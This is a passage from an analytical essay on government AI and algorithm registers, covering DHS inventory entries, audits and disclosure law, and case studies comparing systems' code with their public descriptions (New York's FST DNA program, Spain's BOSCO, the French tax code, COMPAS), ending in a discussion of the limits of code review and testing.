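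A completed field may not help much either. In January 2026 ICE, the immigration enforcement agency within DHS, was already using Mobile Fortify but had not finished its impact assessment, its monitoring plan or an appeal process. EconoTimes quotes the monitoring answer from the updated inventory, dated June 2026: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." ICE gave no monitoring results or error rate. More informatively, the same entry states that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models behind the app, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs. A person whom the app misidentifies can at least learn that the agency making the arrest has not tested the model.

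EconoTimes reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. These conclusions may differ because GAO's finding was about whether the information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also ask whether the public could use it to judge the risks of a particular system. The Mobile Fortify entry suggests that the public could not judge those risks from the inventory.

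Entries can become vaguer over time. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI, but that much of this detail was gone in 2025. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care as before and publishing less about it.

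### False entries

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the best-known audit of the inventories, covered 20 civilian agencies that together listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories. The audit provides little evidence about false descriptions, though people often cite it as proof that the inventories are unreliable. GAO mostly compared the entries with the reporting rules, so many of the faults were blank fields, such as a missing note on whether a system was in use yet. The clearest falsehoods were in two inventories that included software the agencies later decided was not AI.

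In a separate review of how DHS used AI for cybersecurity, GAO found that one of only two entries also listed ordinary software as AI. This mistake does little harm in itself, but it shows that nobody had compared the entry with the software. GAO confirmed that DHS did not routinely verify whether its entries were really AI. The inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the department's reporting as a whole. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the finding that DHS had no formal process to "identify, review, and validate" the data it reported.

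Outsiders can sometimes find a false entry by comparing two versions of the same inventory. DHS posted a revised version in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares it with the January one. In January, DHS listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in July it listed the tool as deployed since June 2025. At least one of these entries must be wrong, and if the later one is correct, ICE used a high-impact system for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. DHS also changed its entry for a Coast Guard system that spots people in the water, from a pilot to operational since September 2024.

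Researchers have used the same method on a much larger scale in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must send a statement of reasons to a public database each time they remove or restrict a user's content, and say whether they used automation. The database records individual decisions rather than systems, but together the statements describe how a platform moderates content. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies.

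When an operator's two accounts of the same thing conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict does not show which one or why. Trujillo and colleagues found that the database's format did not fully suit what the platforms needed to report, which may have caused some of the inconsistencies. Comparing accounts also misses any falsehood that an operator repeats in both.

### The disputed entry for ELITE

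The most serious allegation of a false entry concerns ELITE, a tool that the data company Palantir built for ICE. DHS wrote in its inventory that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals.

404 Media obtained the tool's user guide. According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), the guide describes a map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each person, and a score for how likely the person's address is to be current. Later reporting and sworn testimony from officers indicate that ICE also uses the tool to find "target rich" areas, where it expects to find many people it could deport.

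The evidence is stronger against the first of DHS's two claims, that the tool outputs only addresses. If the guide describes the deployed version, the tool produces dossiers, which contain more than addresses. DHS's wording elsewhere in the inventory also fits badly with the claim. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* quotes a passage that gives the tool's purpose as to "extract accurate addresses and build usable enforcement leads".

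DHS's second claim is that officers review and validate leads before they decide what to do. This may well be true of individual arrests, but it does not address the testimony about areas, because officers could use the map to choose a neighbourhood and still check every name carefully. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues don't treat the matter as settled, and point out that the public still lacks basic facts about the tool's data, its accuracy and how people review its output. The inventory does not provide those facts, though a court or an inspector could obtain them.

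### Who decides that a system counts

DHS's second claim about ELITE affects which requirements apply to it. Under OMB's rules, a use is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular one is not. The agency then does not have to test the system, monitor it, offer appeals or report on these steps. In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46, including ELITE, as presumed high-impact but exempt.

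An agency can therefore write an accurate entry that still defeats most of the inventory's purpose. For example, DHS exempted a network of surveillance towers on the border because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" such as a person or vehicle. In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, does not dispute that the towers send alerts. She argues that border agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed agents go. DHS could reply that an agent at the scene looks at who is there before deciding whether to detain anyone. Both accounts may be true. The label depends on whether sending the agent counts as a decision that significantly affects people, which testing the towers could not settle.

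The previous administration's test was broader, and covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years to see the effect of the change. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, they labeled 175 as high-impact in 2025 and left 32 without the label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label. So most agencies did not use the new wording to empty the category, although Brookings could only match entries by agency and name, and the unmatched entries may have been different. Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether a system is part of the decision process at all.

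New York City has gone further in letting operators decide whether a rule covers them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must get an independent bias audit of the tool each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment, and each employer decides privately whether its tool does.

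Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. The roughly 95% of employers with no audit summary did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used the kind of software it covers and others may have decided that theirs fell outside its definition. An applicant who finds nothing cannot tell these cases from a violation, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

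The city's enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's public helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and staff sent about three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

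### Do operators change their systems?

If an operator changed or withdrew a system because of its register entry, that would be obvious evidence that the register works. The American inventories contain two possible cases. In the July 2026 revision, DHS listed two of ICE's high-impact tools as retired. One was the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person awaiting an immigration decision was to abscond. The other, which ICE had introduced only in January, screened job applicants' résumés.

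The timing suggests that the disclosure rules played a part, but the evidence is weak. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026, and an agency that has publicly labelled a system high-impact cannot easily ignore that deadline. However, FedScoop reports no official reason for either retirement. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studies the inventories, guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended. The résumé tool was retired while ICE was under scrutiny for how it vetted new recruits. Agencies also often retire software, and about 9% of the entries in the 2025 government-wide inventory were for retired uses.

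There is better evidence that agencies responded to the deadline by changing their entries. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. CBP removed the label from a mobile identity system for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its description of the system's safeguards. ICE deleted the safeguard fields for a licence plate reader and reclassified it as a pilot, although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt from the minimum safeguards.

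These edits may be corrections, since a label can be too high or too low. DHS also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and filled in most of the safeguard sections that had been blank. But when duties depend on a label that the operator chooses, changing the entry is often much easier than changing the system. A vague statement of purpose can also help operators avoid those duties.

Criticism from auditors did not quickly improve the inventories either. In 2023 GAO recommended that 15 agencies complete and correct theirs. All 15 recommendations were still open in GAO's 2024 status notes. DHS had sent GAO a newer inventory as proof of progress, but GAO found that gaps remained.

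The inventories have been more useful to overseers and critics. Brookings could count the high-impact uses that lacked safeguard information only because agencies had to list them. Critics of ELITE can now hold DHS to a specific written claim about the tool, where before they could only object to the tool itself. So far, people have learned more about the systems, but there is no sign that this has led DHS to change how ICE uses ELITE.

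### What makes disclosure work elsewhere

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure policies in fields such as food safety, car safety and pollution. They found that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routine decisions of both the people who receive the information and the organizations that disclose it. Recipients have to get the information when they can use it, and change what they do. The organizations then have to notice the change and have a reason to respond.

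Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of disclosure changing behavior, but their health benefit is now in doubt. From 1998, Los Angeles County made restaurants display a grade in the window, so diners saw it as they chose where to eat, and a restaurant with a bad grade could expect to lose customers. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found no evidence that the grades made people healthier. They attributed the fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised illness in southern California before the grades began.

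Registers meet neither of Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions well. Few people read a register before they apply for housing benefit, and those who do cannot apply to another government with a better program, so the office loses nothing if they dislike its entry. Job applicants in New York have slightly more choice, but someone who needs work is unlikely to turn down an employer over a missing bias audit.

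Some changes would bring registers closer to meeting the conditions. Sanders and Schneier point to France, where the law requires agencies to tell people when a decision about them was automated and gives them the right to a human review. People then get the information with the decision, when they have a reason to read it and can act on it. Sanders and Schneier also want agencies to hold public consultations before they adopt a sensitive system, and to respond to the comments. Officials would then hear objections while they can still change the design easily. Both proposals give people a formal right in place of the diner's power to eat elsewhere, so their effect depends on whether reviewers and officials take objections seriously.

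No study seems to have measured whether entering a system in a register changes how its operator behaves. Where a duty to register applies to some agencies before others, researchers could compare how often each group withdrew or altered similar systems or abandoned plans for new ones. They would also need to know about the unregistered systems, and the Dutch auditors had to survey 70 organizations to get even a basic list of those.

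## What has been found when code was checked against its description?

People who read a register can rarely compare its entries with the software. Outsiders have done so in a few cases, by reading the code, rebuilding it, or inferring what it contains from its results. Four of these cases are well documented: a DNA program in New York, an electricity discount in Spain, the French income tax, and an American risk score.

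### A DNA program that left out evidence

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner runs the city's crime laboratory. In 2011 the laboratory started using the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which its staff had designed, on samples containing DNA from two or three people, such as traces on a gun that several people had handled. The news organization ProPublica reported that the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years.

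The laboratory looked at 15 places in the genome, called loci. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. A mixture from three people can therefore contain up to 90 alleles, and as a New York judge explained in *People v. Thompson* (2019), an analyst often cannot tell which of them belong to the same person. Analysts used to say only that a suspect "could be" a contributor. FST put a number on this, the likelihood ratio:

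LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA the laboratory found. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, for example that the mixture came from the defendant and one unknown person. Hd is the defence's hypothesis, for example that it came from two unknown people. A ratio of 100 means the findings are 100 times more probable if the prosecution's hypothesis is true than if the defence's is. It doesn't mean the defendant is 100 times more likely than not to have touched the gun, because that also depends on the other evidence.

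A ratio above 1 supports including the defendant, and a ratio below 1 supports excluding them. The laboratory also translated the ratios into words for juries. A ratio from 1 to 10 was "limited" support, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "strong", and anything higher "very strong".

FST calculated a ratio for each locus and multiplied the ratios together, so leaving out a locus could help either side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three loci gave ratios of 5, 8 and 0.1. The product is 4, which is limited support for the prosecution. If the program ignored the third locus, the product would be 40, which is moderate support. If it ignored only the second, the product would be 0.5, which favours the defence.

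FST did leave out loci, which neither the laboratory's sworn testimony nor its published papers had mentioned. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, describes a function in the code that added up the frequencies of the mixture's alleles at each locus. If those alleles made up 97% or more of all the alleles at that locus in any one of four population groups (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), the function removed the locus from the whole calculation. The program did not show analysts when this happened, so they could not have told a jury.

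### How the function got into the program

The best account of the function's origin comes from a later murder case, *People v Burrus*, in which Chun (2023) summarized the testimony of eight witnesses. The state's Commission on Forensic Science approved FST in December 2010, and the laboratory put it into service on 7 April 2011. The next day, staff noticed a case with a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because neither of the two probabilities in the ratio can be negative. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code, so the program was using wrong figures for some amounts of DNA.

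The laboratory took FST offline, restored the line and added the 97% rule to prevent negative ratios. Staff then reran some samples from the original validation study and tested 1,246 profiles of people who had not contributed to the mixtures. They were satisfied with the results and resumed casework that summer. They did not repeat the full validation or tell the commission about the change.

The rule may not have been necessary. John Buckleton, a forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution, thought that the allele frequencies had not caused the negative ratio and that the laboratory's other changes had fixed it.

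For five years nobody outside the laboratory seems to have known about the rule. Fourteen external auditors spent four days there in 2012 and found nothing wrong, but such auditors check whether procedures meet the standards and do not run the software. The laboratory gave copies of FST to two outside scientists, but neither managed to install it. When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the laboratory refused, calling it proprietary.

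In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in a gun possession case. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found the function, but a protective order stopped him from discussing it freely. In October 2017 the judge lifted the order at ProPublica's request, and the news organization put the code online.

Adams also found a smaller discrepancy in how FST handled drop-out, the test's failure to detect an allele that is present. The laboratory's manual, the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (2016), explains that drop-out rates vary with the amount of DNA and that the program estimates them from validation data. At one locus, however, the code used the same rate, 0.41, for 25, 12.5 and 6.25 picograms of DNA in one type of two-person mixture, although drop-out normally becomes more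 common as the amount falls. Adams testified that he had not seen this limit discussed anywhere except in the code. The laboratory believed that low drop-out rates made its ratios more cautious, so the limit may well have helped defendants, but they had no chance to question it.

### How much the function mattered

Once the code was public, Matthews and colleagues measured the function's effect by running FST with and without it on the 439 mixtures with known contributors from the laboratory's own validation study. The function removed at least one locus from 104 of the mixtures, or 24%.

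They then made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and people who really had contributed to them. The function changed the verbal label in 36 of these, or 2.9%. By the counts in their table, 24 of the 36 changes were towards excluding the person and 12 towards including them. In three comparisons, the function excluded a true contributor who would otherwise have been included. If these people had been guilty defendants, the function would have helped them more often than it hurt them.

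The results for people who did not contribute matter more, because these people stand in for innocent defendants. The researchers took 40 of the mixtures in which the function had removed a locus and compared each with 700 non-contributors, making 28,000 comparisons. With the function on, 23 of these wrongly favoured inclusion, a rate of 0.08%. The paper compares this with the 0.03% that the laboratory reported for its whole validation study, which makes the function look harmful. But Jeanna Matthews, the lead author, testified in court that the version without the function also produced 23 false inclusions. The function therefore can't explain the higher rate, and the 40 mixtures may have been harder than average.

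Both versions produced 23 false inclusions, but five comparisons became false inclusions only when the function was on, so five others must have stopped being false inclusions. The equal totals do not help someone whose comparison was among the first five. According to the paper, people affected "would have no way of knowing that data helpful to their case was dropped".

The paper concludes that the function skewed results for non-contributors towards inclusion. It bases this on plots of the ratios, but in its table of verbal labels, 73 non-contributors moved towards exclusion and only 43 towards inclusion. Both findings can be true, because most non-contributors had ratios so low that even a large change would not alter the label. However, a change of label is much more likely to influence a jury than a change from one very small ratio to another. I think the evidence proves that the function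 changed some individual results, but it is only weak evidence of a general bias against defendants.

These figures come from mixtures that the laboratory made itself or collected under controlled conditions. The function could have removed a locus in more or less than 24% of the 1,350 real cases. Buckleton examined the file in the murder case and found that the function had not affected it, so real cases can be checked this way if somebody still has the data.

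### "Did not affect the methodology"

The laboratory said it had not disclosed the modification because nothing important had changed. Eugene Lien, a laboratory official, stated in a 2017 affidavit that the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program", so the laboratory did not have to submit it to the commission. The laboratory's lawyer wrote that the laboratory still stood behind the science.

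The dispute is partly over the meaning of "methodology". FST still compared the same two hypotheses and multiplied the ratios for the loci, so in a broad sense the method was the same. But a reader of the published account would have expected the program to use every locus with usable data, and in about a quarter of the validation mixtures it did not. The account was incomplete by the standard of faithfulness used earlier, because knowing that the program left out loci would change how a defence expert judged a result.

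The laboratory's later testimony also fits poorly with the affidavit. Craig O'Connor, an assistant director, agreed that the changes met the definition of a "material modification" in national guidelines, which covers any alteration that may have a consequential effect on results. He argued that after such a change the guidelines require only a comparison of old and new results, which the laboratory had done. That is a reasonable defence of how the laboratory tested the change, but it doesn't explain why it told no one.

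Buckleton and James Curran, a statistician, defended the program in more detail. Their short note, *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020), set out the rule. Buckleton later said they wrote the note because people working for the defence were making misstatements about FST in public. The two had also helped to build a near copy of the program. *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues, 2020) used this copy to test loci where a three-person mixture showed five or six different alleles. On average, dropping a six-allele locus lowered the ratio, which favours the defendant, and dropping a five-allele locus raised it. Suspects with rare alleles usually benefited, while those with common alleles often did not.

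Buckleton concluded that the function altered results about equally for the two sides. On cross-examination, Matthews agreed that this was true of the overall statistics from the validation study. So the experts disagree less about the numbers than their papers suggest. The remaining dispute is whether it is enough for errors to balance out. That may be enough for a laboratory that wants to know whether its program is accurate overall. But a defendant has only one result, and if the function wrongly strengthens the evidence in that case, weakening it in someone else's does not undo the harm.

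Buckleton and Curran also denied that the laboratory had hidden the function, since comments in the code clearly explain what it does. The comments are good evidence that the programmers were not trying to deceive anyone, and Matthews and colleagues also found no sign of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defence. But only people allowed to read the code could see the comments. Adele Mitchell, who led FST's development, told Buckleton that a mention of the rule was dropped from a published paper during editing, and he found this plausible. If so, a routine edit left every outside reader misinformed about the program for years.

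Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Defence lawyers and paid defence experts co-wrote the critical paper. Buckleton helped create STRmix, the commercial program that replaced FST in new cases, and Curran wrote the British program on which the laboratory modelled FST.

Official bodies have also disagreed about FST. After defence lawyers complained in 2017, the scientific panel that advises the commission found no merit in the complaint, though it did not decide whether the 97% rule was a material change. One state judge excluded FST evidence in Brooklyn in 2015 and again in Manhattan in *People v. Thompson*, for reasons that went well beyond this function. A New Jersey appeals court rejected FST evidence in 2022. In 2023 Chun admitted it and held that defendants could raise the 97% rule before the jury, which was possible only because a judge had forced the laboratory to release the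 code.

### An electricity discount in Spain

Nobody outside the laboratory could tell from an FST result that something was missing. In Spain, the rules were public law, so people could work out the correct answer themselves.

In Spain, low-income households, large families and some pensioners can get the *bono social*, a discount on their electricity bills. They apply to an electricity company, which enters their details in a government program called BOSCO. The program checks official records and reports whether the applicant qualifies. A published decree set out the rule for eligibility, and the government implicitly claimed that BOSCO applied it.

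Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, had built an online tool to help people check whether they were entitled to the discount. Some of the tool's answers differed from the official decisions. BOSCO might have been wrong, but Civio might also have misread the decree, a user might have entered the wrong income, or the official records might have been out of date. To find out which, Civio needed to see how BOSCO worked, so in 2018 it asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code.

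Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical documents but not the code, because it thought intellectual property law protected the code. Civio compared the documents with the decree and reported in 2019 that BOSCO was refusing people who met the legal conditions. The specification described BOSCO accurately enough to show that the program did not follow the law. Many operators publish only a summary of the law, which would not have revealed the error.

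A household that BOSCO wrongly refused paid the full price for its electricity unless it appealed, and to appeal it had to suspect that the program was at fault. The documents could show which kinds of applicant the design treated wrongly, but not how many there were, or whether the programmers had made further mistakes when they turned the specification into code. Because the documents could not reveal such coding mistakes, Civio went to court for the source code.

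The government argued mainly that releasing the code would infringe intellectual property and help attackers find weaknesses in a system connected to sensitive personal data, rather than that BOSCO was correct. Two courts accepted these arguments. Spain's Supreme Court overruled them in September 2025 (judgment 1119/2025) and recognised Civio's right to the source code.

The Supreme Court started from the right of access to public information, which it connected to the constitution and to democratic control of government. It reasoned that when an administration uses a program to decide who receives a social benefit, citizens need to be able to find out how the program works and check that it follows the law.

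It then weighed the two objections against that interest. The judges gave intellectual property less weight than they would have for a private company, because the program belonged to the administration and served a public function. They accepted that publishing code can carry security risks, but did not think those risks justified a complete refusal in this case. They also noted that outside scrutiny can help to find and repair weaknesses. Security engineers often make the same point, although it depends on someone competent examining the code and the ministry fixing the problems they report.

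The judgment matters beyond BOSCO because almost any agency could raise the same two objections. It does not require every program to be public, since the judges weighed the interests in one case and might rule differently on a fraud detection system. It also came about seven years after Civio's request, which is a long wait for a household that cannot pay its electricity bill.

It is unclear whether the ministry has handed over the code since the judgment. If Civio gets only the current version, it will face the same difficulty that La Quadrature du Net had with Cnaf's score, because a program that the ministry has since corrected cannot be used to explain a refusal from 2018.

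### A tax program that nobody outside could run

The French tax authority had already published most of the kind of code that Civio was requesting in its own country. The public finances directorate calculates income tax with a program whose rules are written in M, a language it created for the purpose around 1990. In 2016, after a researcher took the ministry to court, the government released the rules, about 90,000 lines in all. This appeared to make the French income tax one of the most thoroughly described decision systems in the world.

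In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021), the computer scientists Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko reported that the published part of the tax software could not reproduce a tax bill. The tax directorate had kept private, for security reasons, another 35,000 lines of C code that controlled how the rules ran. Some essential data was also missing.

The missing code mattered because the program has to apply the rules several times to the same household. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the law lets a household use certain tax breaks but caps the total saving at €10,000. The program first calculates the tax without the tax breaks, which gives €30,000, and then with them, which gives €16,000. The saving of €14,000 is above the cap, so the household owes €20,000. Someone who had only the rules and ran them once with all the tax breaks would get €16,000,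 which is €4,000 too low, even though every line they had read was correct.

Readers also needed to know exactly how the computer executed the rules. M treats a box the taxpayer left empty differently from a box containing zero. It also has its own arithmetic conventions, such as giving zero when a number is divided by zero, where most languages would report an error. If a programmer translated the rules into an ordinary language without knowing this, the new program would sometimes calculate a different tax bill.

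Merigoux and colleagues worked out these conventions from the published rules and the official system's behaviour, and wrote them down as a mathematical definition of the language. They then built Mlang, an open-source compiler that turns the rules into a program a computer can run. With the directorate's cooperation, they learned what the private C code did and replaced it with a much shorter program in a new language they designed to sit on top of M. The rebuilt system reproduced the results in the directorate's private test cases.

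So the published rules were true, as far as the tests could show, but a reader could not use them to check a tax bill. Under the definition of faithfulness, this gap matters if readers think they can, as many people in 2016 presumably did. It matters less to someone who only wants to see how the program treats one tax credit. There is no sign that the private code calculated anyone's tax incorrectly.

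Unlike the New York laboratory and the Spanish ministry, the directorate worked with the researchers, gave them access to its tests, and by 2021 had begun to move its production system to Mlang. Its old compiler was becoming hard to maintain, and few people still understood it. The researchers were offering to solve a problem the directorate already had, which probably made them more welcome than critics who went to court.

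Merigoux went on to help design Catala, a language in which programmers write each piece of code beside the passage of law it carries out, so that a lawyer can review the two together. Merigoux, Chataigner and Protzenko described it in *Catala* (2021). They tested the language by programming the rules for French family benefits, and in doing so they found an error in the official implementation, although they had not set out to investigate a complaint.

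### A risk score that does not seem to fit its formula

Outsiders had neither the code nor the vendor's cooperation when they checked COMPAS, a commercial product that courts and prisons in several American states use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the exact calculation secret but has published a general formula for one of the COMPAS scores, the risk of violent reoffending. The formula multiplies each of five inputs by a weight and adds the results. The inputs are the person's age, their age at first arrest, and three measures, which cover past violence, education and employment, and failure to comply with earlier court orders.

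Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tested this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They used records of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which journalists had obtained to investigate whether COMPAS was biased against Black people. The records included each person's age, criminal history and score, but not all the answers that went into the score.

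The researchers worked without the missing answers by looking at the lowest score at each age. In the published formula, a history of violence or of non-compliance can only raise the score. The people with the lowest scores should therefore have almost nothing on their record, so their scores depend almost entirely on age. Their age at first arrest is also close to their current age, so the two age terms change together. If the weights are fixed, each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. With an invented weight of 0.05 for the two terms combined, the lowest score would fall by 0.5 between ages 20 and 30, and by 0.5 again between 40 and 50. On a graph of score against age, the lowest points would form a straight line.

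The bottom edge of the scores, plotted against age, was a curve. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not seem to depend on age in the way its vendor had stated. They called this a hypothesis because they could not inspect the formula. The edge might also bend if the people with the lowest scores at some ages had unusual answers to questions missing from the data, or if clerks had entered some ages or records incorrectly. Because there were thousands of defendants and the curve was smooth, I think these explanations are less likely than a formula that treats age differently, though still possible.

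The difference affected a large public argument about the fairness of COMPAS, which researchers debated for years without having seen its formula. The journalists had concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores even after allowing for age, criminal history and other factors, but they had made their own assumption about how the score depended on age. When Rudin and colleagues removed the curved effect of age that they had inferred, they found that the remaining scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. This does not make COMPAS fair, because criminal history partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest.

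Two of the vendor's employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2020) that the critics had misunderstood the product. For example, the COMPAS risk scores use only a small part of the questionnaire, but people often say that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, which is roughly the length of the whole questionnaire. This correction is useful, and it illustrates how easily outsiders go wrong when they reconstruct a system from the outside. But the company did not release the full calculation, which would have settled the question about age at once. A defendant still cannot work out from the published formula how much being 22 added to their score.

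This is the weakest of the four findings because it compares a description with an inference about the code, not with the code itself. How much outsiders can learn from such inferences depends on their access and what they are looking for.

### Why the cases give no rate

In all four cases the checkers needed something independent to compare the system with. Matthews and colleagues had mixtures with known contributors, Civio had the decree, Merigoux and colleagues had the official test cases, and Rudin and colleagues had a published formula specific enough to test.

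Except in the COMPAS case, where the result is still in dispute, getting access also took an order from a court or a transparency council, or the operator's help. There was no evidence in any of the four cases that an operator had lied. A hurried repair, a faulty specification and an incomplete release were enough to mislead people. This fits the earlier argument that fines for false descriptions would do little about mistakes the operator has not noticed, although the New York laboratory knew about its change.

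Four systems out of four failed to match their descriptions, but this is very weak evidence of how common such failures are, because most of the systems were examined after problems were already suspected. Defence lawyers had been fighting FST for years before they saw the code. Civio investigated because its tool disagreed with official decisions, and COMPAS was already notorious. Arkansas's program for allocating home care attracted scrutiny because people were losing care, and Australia's Robodebt scheme because people were receiving debts they did not owe. Only the French tax researchers started without a particular suspicion of error, and theirs is also the case where the published rules proved correct.

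Suppose a country has 1,000 systems, and people investigate only where they have good reason to suspect a fault. The first four investigations might find four faults whether 50 of the systems have false descriptions or 500 do. Checks that find no fault are also less likely to become known, since a journalist who spends a year confirming that a benefits program works as described has no obvious story to publish.

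The bias may also run in the other direction. Anyone who knew the decree could see that the answers in Spain were wrong, whereas the 97% rule produced likelihood ratios that looked normal. Faults that produce normal-looking results can go unsuspected for years, so there may be many more of them than the known cases suggest.

To estimate how often descriptions fail to match their systems, auditors would have to pick systems at random, including ones nobody complains about, get full access to each, and publish the matches along with the mismatches. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a mismatch. The published code for the French tax program, for example, could not produce a tax bill, but every published rule was true, so a strict auditor would count it as a mismatch and a lenient one would not.

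## Can an outsider tell whether a description is true?

Most people who want to check a description have neither a court order nor the operator's help. What they can learn depends on whether they can read the code, run the system, or both. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls reading the code a static method and running the system a dynamic one. In a dynamic check, the analyst either watches real cases go through the system or submits invented ones, which are more powerful because the analyst can choose them.

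### Reading the code

An analyst who reads a program can learn what data it takes in and at which values its behaviour changes. For a program as short as the housing office's, this may be enough to tell whether the description is true.

Many people can read a longer program without noticing a flaw. In April 2014, security researchers announced a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. To check that a connection still worked, a visitor's computer could send a server a short message, state its length, and ask the server to repeat it. The server did not check the stated length. If someone sent one letter and claimed to have sent 60,000, the server returned the letter followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords.

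This was a common kind of programming error in code that anyone could read, but it went unnoticed for two years. Kroll and colleagues add that even the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns the tools were built to detect.

Nobody had tried to hide Heartbleed, but people can be very good at hiding harmful code deliberately. Programmers hold a contest to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but does something harmful, such as miscounting votes.

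Reading a program's code also doesn't show everything that affects what the program does. Most programs rely on other software, and a different version of it can change what the same line of code does. Settings, live data and the time of day can also affect the result. For a learned model, the code may show only how the developers trained it, while the rule that decides cases is in the weights. And someone who reads published code usually has to trust the operator's word that it is the code in use.

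### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it behaves in a given way, if some programs behave that way and others don't. Sometimes refusing an applicant because of their district is one such behavior. No tool can therefore check every program and always report correctly whether a description of that behavior is true.

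The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of district bans. They could take any program and write a new one that runs the old program and, if it finishes, refuses everyone from one district. The new program bans the district only if the old one finishes, so running the detector on the new program would show whether the old one finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this, so there cannot be a perfect detector.

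The theorem does not prevent anyone from working out what a particular program does. For example, an analyst can verify in a few minutes that a program admits people aged 18 or over. A tool for checking programs can also avoid ever giving a wrong answer, if it sometimes answers "don't know". Programmers can make checking easier by using languages that prevent some mistakes, including the kind that caused Heartbleed, or by supplying a proof with the program.

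Kroll and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that observers "can never be certain" a system has a property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. This is sensible advice about large systems, but it isn't true of very small ones and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

### How many tests are enough?

Someone who can run a system can try every possible input only if there are few enough of them. If the housing program used only income, in whole euros from 0 to 10,000, this would take 10,001 tests. With ten fields of that size, there would be about 10⁴⁰ combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

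Testers therefore use a sample. Suppose that a system departs from its description in a fraction *e* of cases, and that a tester picks cases at random. Each test has a probability of 1 − *e* of missing the departures, so *n* independent tests all miss them with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

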